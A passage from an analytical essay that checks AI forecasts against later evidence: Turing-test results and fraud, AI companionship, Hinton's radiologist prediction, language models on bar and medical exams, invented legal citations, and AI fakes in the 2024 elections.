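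Turing's prediction was also demanding, because it required that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now speak this way, but they can still expect contradiction, from Marcus among others. The change in language came late, and the change in educated opinion is incomplete. Passing the test probably caused little of either change, since the Sentience Institute and Elon surveys both took place before the March 2025 preprint. Everyday use of chatbots is a more likely cause.

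### Impersonation and fraud

Jones and Bergen warn of "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for machines that pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, sell products or win votes.

The experiments support the first step of this threat, that people may not notice when a stranger online is a machine. They understate it in one respect, because interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, while the target of a fraud may never consider the possibility. A program too weak to pass the test could still be useful to a criminal, so there is no reason to expect fraud to begin when a model reaches 50 percent.

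Fraud also involves the harder steps of finding a target, winning enough trust to get money or information, and avoiding being caught. Jones and Bergen did not test whether a model could persuade anyone to hand over anything, and they suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well it can keep up a long deception. Human fraudsters can already hold a convincing conversation, so a model mainly lets them hold many at once, cheaply.

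The effect is difficult to measure because if victims cannot tell a machine from a person, as the experiments suggest, their complaints will not show which one deceived them. A rise in total losses would not settle the question, because fraud can grow for other reasons. Investigators would need other evidence, such as chat logs seized from fraudsters or model developers' records of misuse. The warning is plausible, but the Turing test results do not show how much extra fraud has followed.

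### Companionship

Jones and Bergen also predict that people may spend more time with simulated companions, at the expense of real relationships. The first part is already happening. Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with language models, and that a third of them, or about 9 percent of adult internet users, consider their bot a friend (*Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*).

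Many of these people also rely on the bots for advice. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 companion users, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 41 percent had consulted their bot about major financial questions and 31 percent about major family issues, such as whether to have children. Eleven percent had asked for help deciding how to vote.

A machine does not have to pass as human to provide companionship. People who open ChatGPT or Claude for company generally know that they are talking to software, and the models do not have to present themselves as human. Fluent conversation makes it possible both to provide companionship and to pass the Turing test, but passing the test does not cause the companionship. This fits Rapaport's argument that passing is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking a model's answers at face value.

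It is less clear whether bots are replacing human relationships. Some companion users told the Elon researchers that they preferred the bots to people, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a bot. Testing the prediction would require comparing the same people's contact with friends and family before and after they began using a bot.

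## Reading medical images and the jobs of radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016, at a machine-learning conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added that it might take ten years. The New Republic quotes this hedge, but some later accounts leave it out.

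The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton forecast a milestone, that software would read images better than people, and he was an expert on that. His advice also assumed a consequence, that hospitals would then need few new radiologists. That depended on matters he knew less about, such as what else radiologists do and how many scans other doctors order. Even the longer of Hinton's two time limits ran out in 2026, so both the forecast and the advice can now be judged.

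### How well the software reads

A system seemed to reach the milestone within a year. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on almost 100,000 chest X-rays, then compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 others. They did not check the answers against confirmed diagnoses. Instead they scored each reader, human or machine, by how well its answers matched those of the other readers. Their measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of a reader's positive calls that are right) and recall R (the share of positive cases the reader finds):

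F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, but the best of them scored 0.442. The radiologists also had to work without a side view or any information about the patient. In *Premature Autopsy* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls that in the early 1980s his chest radiologist would call the same faint smudge normal in one patient and a sign of AIDS-related pneumonia in another, depending on the patient's age and sexuality.

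CheXNet's accuracy also depended on where the X-rays came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt it and tested it on images from three hospital systems. They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It scored 0.725 on images from Indiana, too close to the NIH score to show a real drop.

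A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images at first seemed to do much better, scoring 0.931 on new images from the two together, but it scored only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 percent of the NIH ones, so a rule that considered only which hospital an image came from would have scored 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly. The combined model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of its apparent skill probably came from recognising the hospital.

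Later systems have stronger evidence behind them, especially for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that, working alone, outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists on research test sets. It also cites a review in which AI did only about as well as the people who made the original readings in real screening programmes. Hinton's forecast about reading has therefore come true for some tasks, but these results do not cover everything a radiologist might notice in a scan.

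### Radiologists' jobs since 2016

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The same article cites a recruiting site that counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016.

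Hospitals kept training radiologists despite the advice to stop. Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 residency places (specialist training posts) in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024.

Some students took the warning seriously. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 percent of radiology residency places, which Wachter attributes to fear that the career was too risky. By 2024 the number of American students choosing the field had nearly doubled. Graduates of foreign schools could take the other places, so the 41 percent does not show how many fewer radiologists the country trained. But residency lasts five or six years, so anyone the forecast put off in 2020 would otherwise be starting work about now, during a shortage.

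The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a commentary from people who run training programmes for such jobs, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Technologists take images but do not interpret them, so their shortage is evidence of demand for scans but little evidence of how well AI reads them.

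None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The American population has aged and more people have health insurance, so hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without the software. But Hinton's advice made sense only if the country already had enough radiologists, and thousands of vacancies show that it did not.

### Narrow tools, approval and liability

Most radiology software looks for one finding in one kind of image. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the models on the market, according to Works in Progress, but those conditions account for a minority of American scans. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a system found a break in one forearm bone but missed another break an inch away, in a bone its makers had not trained it on. A radiologist reading the abdominal scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss has to consider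 hundreds of possible diagnoses, and a few single-purpose detectors leave most of that work to the radiologist.

This limit is weakening. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared chest X-ray software that derives from one broadly trained model and detects several kinds of abnormality. Other companies are working on software that drafts whole reports. The FDA gave one such product "breakthrough" status in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and another in November, according to the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell the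 product.

Broader software would still face rules that assume a doctor is involved. If a doctor will check the results, the maker has to show only that its tool matches others already on the market. If the tool will work alone, the maker must also show that it will reject images it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, is one of the few tools that may work alone. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the condition, requires two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. A company that retrains its model needs a new approval, which Wachter says can cost $1 million or more for each condition.

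Payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read studies alone would lose that income, however accurate the software was.

According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a brief item on a small news site, the company Vara won European certification in September to report normal mammograms in 32 countries with no radiologist reviewing them. If this is right, and screening programmes in those countries begin to use fewer radiologists while American clinics do not, that would be good evidence that regulation had been the main obstacle. It is too early to see such an effect.

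Hospitals also need someone to pay for mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR instead promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they use it as instructed. Other companies confident in their products could do the same, so for them lack of insurance is probably a smaller obstacle than approval and payment.

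### How much time faster reading could save

Even with unlimited permission to use AI, radiologists would still have had work other than reading images. A 2012 study that followed radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, talked to other doctors, taught and performed procedures.

This limits how much faster reading can raise output. Let p be the share of working time that goes on reading, and suppose software makes reading s times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so each radiologist's output is multiplied by

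1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As reading becomes instant, p/s falls to zero and the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − p). When p is 0.36, the limit is 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

A reader commenting on the Works in Progress article objects that 36 percent is too low for the radiologists people usually mean when they talk about replacement. The study's total includes meals, personal time, and teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do. The limit is much higher for radiologists who mostly read images.

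| Share of time spent reading | Output if reading takes half as long | Output if reading is instant | Staff needed for the same work if reading is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.22 times | 1.56 times | 64% |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 2 times | 50% |
| 70% | 1.54 times | 3.3 times | 30% |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 10 times | 10% |

The calculation assumes that all other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Teaching probably does not, so the true limit may be somewhat higher even for the radiologists in the 2012 study.

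In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton explains that his idea of the job came from an extreme case, a former student who did not much like people and only interpreted scans. For someone like that, p is 1 and the formula sets no limit.

Actual savings have been far smaller than any of these limits. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software saves close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of reports. Saving an hour in an eight-hour shift would raise output by about 14 percent. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an AI optimist, told the student publication Issue Number One that AI adds to his work because he has to check its results.

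The limit does not explain why the number of radiologists grew. A 36 percent cut in the staff needed would still be a drastic loss of jobs. To avoid losing jobs, the amount of work would have to rise by at least 56 percent.

### More scans

Demand for scans rose the same way in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year, and nobody lost their job. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department also fell, from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded to the faster reports by ordering more scans, including whole-body CT for injuries that would not previously have justified it. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose 60 percent.

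Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper or easier to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending or effort rises. Hinton now gives it as the first reason his forecast failed. He told Big Technology that "health care is elastic", meaning that cheaper reading leads to more scans.

That is a good reason to doubt that better software will soon reduce the number of radiologists, but it explains less about the past ten years. Radiology caseloads grew 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, yet only around 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, and some of those users found that it slowed them down. Software with so little effect on the cost of reading scans cannot have caused most of the growth. Radiologists would have stayed busy without AI, because people over 65 have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population,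 and emergency doctors order scans to save time and to protect themselves against lawsuits.

### Two rounds of computer-aided mammography

An earlier kind of radiology software spread quickly and still failed, so slow adoption cannot explain every disappointment in the field. In the 1990s companies developed programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In trials, radiologists who used them were more accurate than those who did not. The FDA approved the first program in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid an extra $7 for each mammogram read with one. By 2010 American clinics used these programs for about 74 percent of mammograms.

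The benefit did not appear in ordinary practice. In a study of about 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies afterward but did not find more cancers. A later review of many studies found that the software led doctors to call back 10 percent more women without detecting more cancers. It also found that adding a second human reader detected more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

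Part of the problem was how doctors reacted to the software's marks. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read a set of mammograms with the marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without them found 68 percent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Fear of missing a cancer could also make doctors too cautious. Wachter thinks that many did not want to overrule a warning, so they ordered biopsies they would otherwise have considered unnecessary.

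Newer software has done better in Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software first rated the risk of each mammogram, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the higher detection rate in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women could have been due to chance. The full result was clearer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false alarms and 44 percent less reading.

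Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of them would have become dangerous. One check is to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This showed that AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method, but not that it was better.

Nearly all of the saving came from dropping the second reader. About 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which cuts the number of readings per 100 women from 200 to 110, or by 45 percent. Denmark's national programme reported a similar result outside a randomised trial, with 33.5 percent less work for readers. American clinics normally use a single reader, so they could save time this way only if the software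 read some mammograms alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests this may be possible. AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the study's standard for being no worse.

The older programs gave radiologists something extra to consider, whereas the Swedish system removed a step. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist quoted by Wachter, wants someone else to drive, but he compares most current tools to a passenger who keeps pointing out hazards. Radiologists can also trust AI too much. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after the AI gave them a wrong answer.

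The time saved will not necessarily eliminate radiologists' jobs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that new guidelines extending screening to younger and older women will increase the workload.

### Wrong or early

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In the June 2026 interview he said he had been "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. He also remembered making the original remark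 in a lecture at a hospital, not as a public statement, but Gans recalls him sharing a stage with two other leading AI researchers and links to a video.

The forecast about reading can reasonably be called "early", since software already does some of this work as well as radiologists and can detect a growing range of findings. The predicted effect on jobs is "absent" in the terms of the earlier table, because ten years passed and the number of radiologists rose. Wachter offers a new forecast, so far without a date or a definite direction. He suspects that Hinton may yet prove right over several decades, but allows that the same number of radiologists may end up reading far more scans.

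The advice was wrong even if radiologists' jobs eventually disappear. A doctor who started training in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022 and could have decades of work before that happens. If American programmes had stopped taking trainees when Hinton spoke, the country would have had almost no newly trained radiologists for the past four or five years, and hospitals would have had fewer people able to check the software. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) points out that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

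Gans concludes that because radiology seemed unusually exposed to AI, its survival should make people more confident about other jobs. The evidence supports this only for jobs with similar protections. Licensing rules, varied work, growing demand and the serious consequences of errors have helped protect radiologists. Content moderation has much less such protection, and machines already make 94 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

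## Passing the bar exam and medical licensing exams

Radiology software learned one part of a doctor's work, but in 2023 language models seemed to show a more general ability when they passed the exams that qualify people as lawyers and doctors. OpenAI announced in March that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. A month earlier, researchers led by Tiffany Kung had reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of about 60 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam. A Microsoft team then found that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above that mark.

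Models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, as Bean, Payne and colleagues note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that some legal evaluators have moved on to longer tasks, such as writing briefs, and that even the strongest models still make mistakes on these tasks that could hurt a client.

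### How GPT-4 compared with human test-takers

Half the marks in the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The later dispute was about how many test-takers it had outscored, not whether it had passed.

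The exam has no official percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its percentile figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois gave roughly the same percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median February score was about 264, compared with 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February candidates.

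Martínez recalculated the percentile for three other groups. The figures for the July group come from an Illinois chart. For the other two, Martínez estimated the average and spread of scores from national data and assumed that the scores followed a bell curve.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
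| First-timers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row shows a range because the paper's abstract and table give different figures. The result is lower than in the row above because the last row compares GPT-4 only with those who passed. Suppose 30 out of 100 first-timers fail. If GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, it beats all 30 who failed and 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46 percent of those who passed.

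Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded its written answers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the re-estimate. Martínez has the better case on the choice of comparison group, because people who keep failing the exam are a poor stand-in for lawyers. The low written result matters more than the overall percentile, since lawyers spend far more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions.

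### Predictions for lawyers and doctors

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in March 2023 that AI could automate 44 percent of legal tasks in the United States. They were estimating exposure to automation, not forecasting job losses, so employment figures cannot refute the estimate. In early 2025 Bill Gates predicted that AI would make great medical advice free and commonplace within a decade, or by about 2035. Bean and colleagues describe a related hope, with no date, that chatbots could become a "new front door" to healthcare and relieve overstretched health services.

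Martínez's own prediction was less hopeful. If people overrated the models' legal ability, they might rely on the models when they should not. Lawyers would then serve their clients badly, and people without lawyers would represent themselves less well.

### Why a good exam for people can be a bad one for machines

An exam can test only a small part of what a job requires. Exams still work fairly well for people because those who have the tested knowledge usually also have the skills the exam leaves out. Someone who can answer questions about contract law has normally spent years reading real cases, and can be expected to look up a case before citing it or to ask a client for a missing document.

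A language model learns from text, so there is no reason to expect it to have the same combination of abilities as a human candidate. It may know more law than most graduates and still cite a case that does not exist, a mistake few human candidates would make. Martínez adds that the model in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, since its training data covers so much of the material. He also doubts that the bar exam measures even human lawyers well, because it tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state.

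Medical exam questions describe a patient in a tidy paragraph, so someone has already decided which facts matter. In practice, a doctor has to find those facts by asking, because patients often do not know which symptoms are important.

### Chatbots and the public

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when the patient has to describe the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

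The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o (340 people), one used Llama 3 (343) and one used Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, imagining themselves as the patient, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows percentages of cases.

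| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of just under half. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

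Many participants left out important details. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in only seven of those did the participant add symptoms later. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often did not include it in their answer. They had some reason to be selective, since the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of the suggestions were right. But only 38.7 percent of the conditions that participants finally listed were right, so they were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

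Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-style questions on the same medical conditions and found almost no relationship between these scores and how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent while its users scored under 20 percent. Tests in which a second language model played the patient were also a poor guide, because the simulated patients did better than real people and failed on different scenarios.

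The study's participants were not ill and had little at stake, and current models are much stronger than the three it tested. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. But Bean and colleagues found no sign that models with better exam scores helped people more, so higher scores since then are not a good reason to expect newer models to help more.

### Trials in which AI helped

Giving doctors access to a language model does not necessarily help them much. Bean and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another experiment in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one. In the second experiment, the model alone did better than both groups.

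A study in Nairobi had a better result. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors judged that those with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the study is useful because the tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the British participants. The tool worked from the clinician's notes, so it did not depend on a patient knowing what to type. It warned clinicians only when it found a possible mistake, and they had the training to judge the warning. Penda also had to encourage its staff to use the tool before the benefits appeared.

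In a 2023 experiment by Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz, law students with GPT-4 finished four legal tasks about 12 to 32 percent faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz and others later tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, and Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. Both improved the quality of students' work and raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on five of six tasks. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent AI submitted about as little of it as students without AI.

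These results are good evidence that AI can speed up legal drafting. They do not show how much time a law firm would save, because the students completed set assignments and nobody had to sign the work and take responsibility for it.

### Invented citations in court

Martínez's warning about lawyers had already begun to come true when the paper appeared. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, punished two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Specialised tools reduce this problem but have not removed it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others in which legal research systems that look up real documents gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

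Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. One entry concerns a Canadian lawyer who cited a nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". In December 2025 the database had about 712 decisions, around 90 percent from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) separately counts British cases, both suspected and confirmed.

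The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November, when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin mainly credits better models and thinks there were never that many cases, all things considered. His database misses false citations that no judge noticed, but even several times as many cases would be few compared with the millions of lawsuits filed each year.

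Other mistakes may be replacing the invented cases. Hicks describes tests in which AI-written briefs conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A clerk can discover in seconds that a cited case does not exist, but noticing a missing argument takes a lawyer who knows the client's case. AI-assisted filings may therefore still be unreliable even if fewer of them contain invented citations.

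### Rules on who may practise

Licensing rules could keep software out of law and medicine even if it did the work perfectly. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, whose company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to have an AI program coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. Browder dropped the plan after state bar officials threatened prosecution, so nobody found out how well the program would have done. The software may also have lacked the ability to do a lawyer's work. The US Federal Trade Commission later took action against DoNotPay's advertising, saying the company had never tested whether its product was as good as a human lawyer.

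Tasks that people may do without a licence help separate the two causes. Anyone may decide whether their own headache needs an ambulance, and most courts let people represent themselves. No rule restricted the British participants, yet the chatbots did not help them. People representing themselves also account for most known cases of invented citations. Licensing therefore cannot fully explain the modest effects so far, at least with the models those people used.

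The rules also protect some jobs better than others. A licensed lawyer has to take responsibility for a court filing, but the research behind it doesn't have to come from a junior lawyer. A firm could legally use AI for that research and hire fewer junior lawyers while keeping all its senior ones.

### Legal jobs and junior hiring

Total employment shows no sign of collapse. American legal employment rose by 2,400 jobs to a record high in October 2026, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. But FindLaw points out that the government data behind such figures do not separate beginners from experienced staff.

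NALP, which tracks law graduates' careers, provides better evidence on beginners. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*, report that 92.8 percent of that year's graduates had jobs by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6 percent had jobs that require a law licence. Yet the number of jobs fell by 7.7 percent, to 32,619. The employment rate held up largely because there were also 7 percent fewer graduates. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates, the first drop since the class of 2014.

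Gray asks whether generative AI contributed to the fall. It clearly does not explain all of it, because a government hiring freeze helped cut the number of graduates in federal jobs by 37 percent, and public interest groups lost funding. AI is a more plausible cause of the fall at the largest firms, but the timing makes this less likely. These firms recruit mainly through summer placements, and Above the Law notes that they had already reduced summer recruiting in 2023 and 2024. Few firms could have reorganised their work around GPT-4 within months of its release. They had also hired unusually heavily after the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway.

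AI may matter more for later classes. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. In *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI*, So (2026) reports that use is more uneven among earlier graduates. Above the Law also cites a report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting in which most firms planned to favour experienced recruits over new graduates through 2027. This is consistent with AI taking over beginners' tasks, though firms may also prefer people they do not have to train.

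Employment data for law graduates will be hard to interpret over the next few years. The class of 2028 is the largest entering class in 13 years, according to LSAC, which runs the American law school admission test, so its employment rate could fall even if AI replaced nobody. A better measure would be the number of junior jobs at firms that use AI heavily, compared with similar firms that do not.

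## Convincing fakes and the elections of 2024 and 2026

Nobody needs a licence to spread a false story, so the rules that slowed AI's entry into law and medicine gave little protection against propaganda. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into several paragraphs of plausible news. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had found that readers often considered the model's text credible.

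The full release is a rough test of whether the delay prevented anything. If the delay had been holding back large numbers of false stories, they should have appeared once anyone could download the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that people had similar fears before the 2020 US election, and again in 2023 when Meta released LLaMA, a much more powerful model. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence that LLaMA or any other language model had been used to persuade voters on a large scale.

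Defenders of the staged release can answer that caution did little harm, since outside researchers waited nine months for the full model and had smaller versions to study in the meantime. This is a fair defence of the decision because nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use GPT-2. But it does not make the forecast right, and false alarms do harm if they lead people to dismiss later warnings.

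### Forecasts for 2024

The fears were much more widespread by 2024, when many large democracies held elections. In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects other warnings, including the journalist Mark Scott's 2023 phrase "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a 2024 article by Pranshu Verma and Cat Zakrzewski that raised the prospect that "elections get screwed up". In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, 86 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

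Most of these warnings didn't specify how large the effect would be or how to measure it. The American Prospect (2026) gives a more testable version, in which election officials, social media managers and AI developers feared that fakes would deceive voters and sway results. It concludes that this "AI apocalypse" did not arrive, perhaps partly because the fakes were not yet very good. AI-made images often showed hands with too many or too few fingers, so 2024 was an imperfect test of what convincing fakes would do.

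Cloned voices were already more convincing than fake images. Before the New Hampshire presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. The call seems to have had little effect, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it could work only on people who believed the president was calling to ask them not to vote.

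### The study of 78 cases

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide and sorted them by intent. A fabricated recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, but a parody, a chatbot's mistaken answer or a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI did not.

By this standard, 39 of the 78 cases were not deceptive. Excluding four financial scams that used politicians' faces raises the share to 39 of 74. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently wanted to improve their materials rather than mislead. One Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out typed messages when he met voters.

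For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the two researchers estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The Biden call used a single recording, which an impersonator could have made. In India, someone made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" from a video. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-made content.

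This is good evidence that the known fakes did not depend on AI. It is weaker evidence of how many fakes there were, because WIRED could record only those that somebody noticed. A German Marshall Fund list, which began a few months earlier and has 133 entries, has the same limit. The cost estimates are also for single items. A few hundred dollars would not pay for 10,000 messages, each written for a different reader, so AI could still have an advantage in personalised propaganda.

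### Demand and distribution

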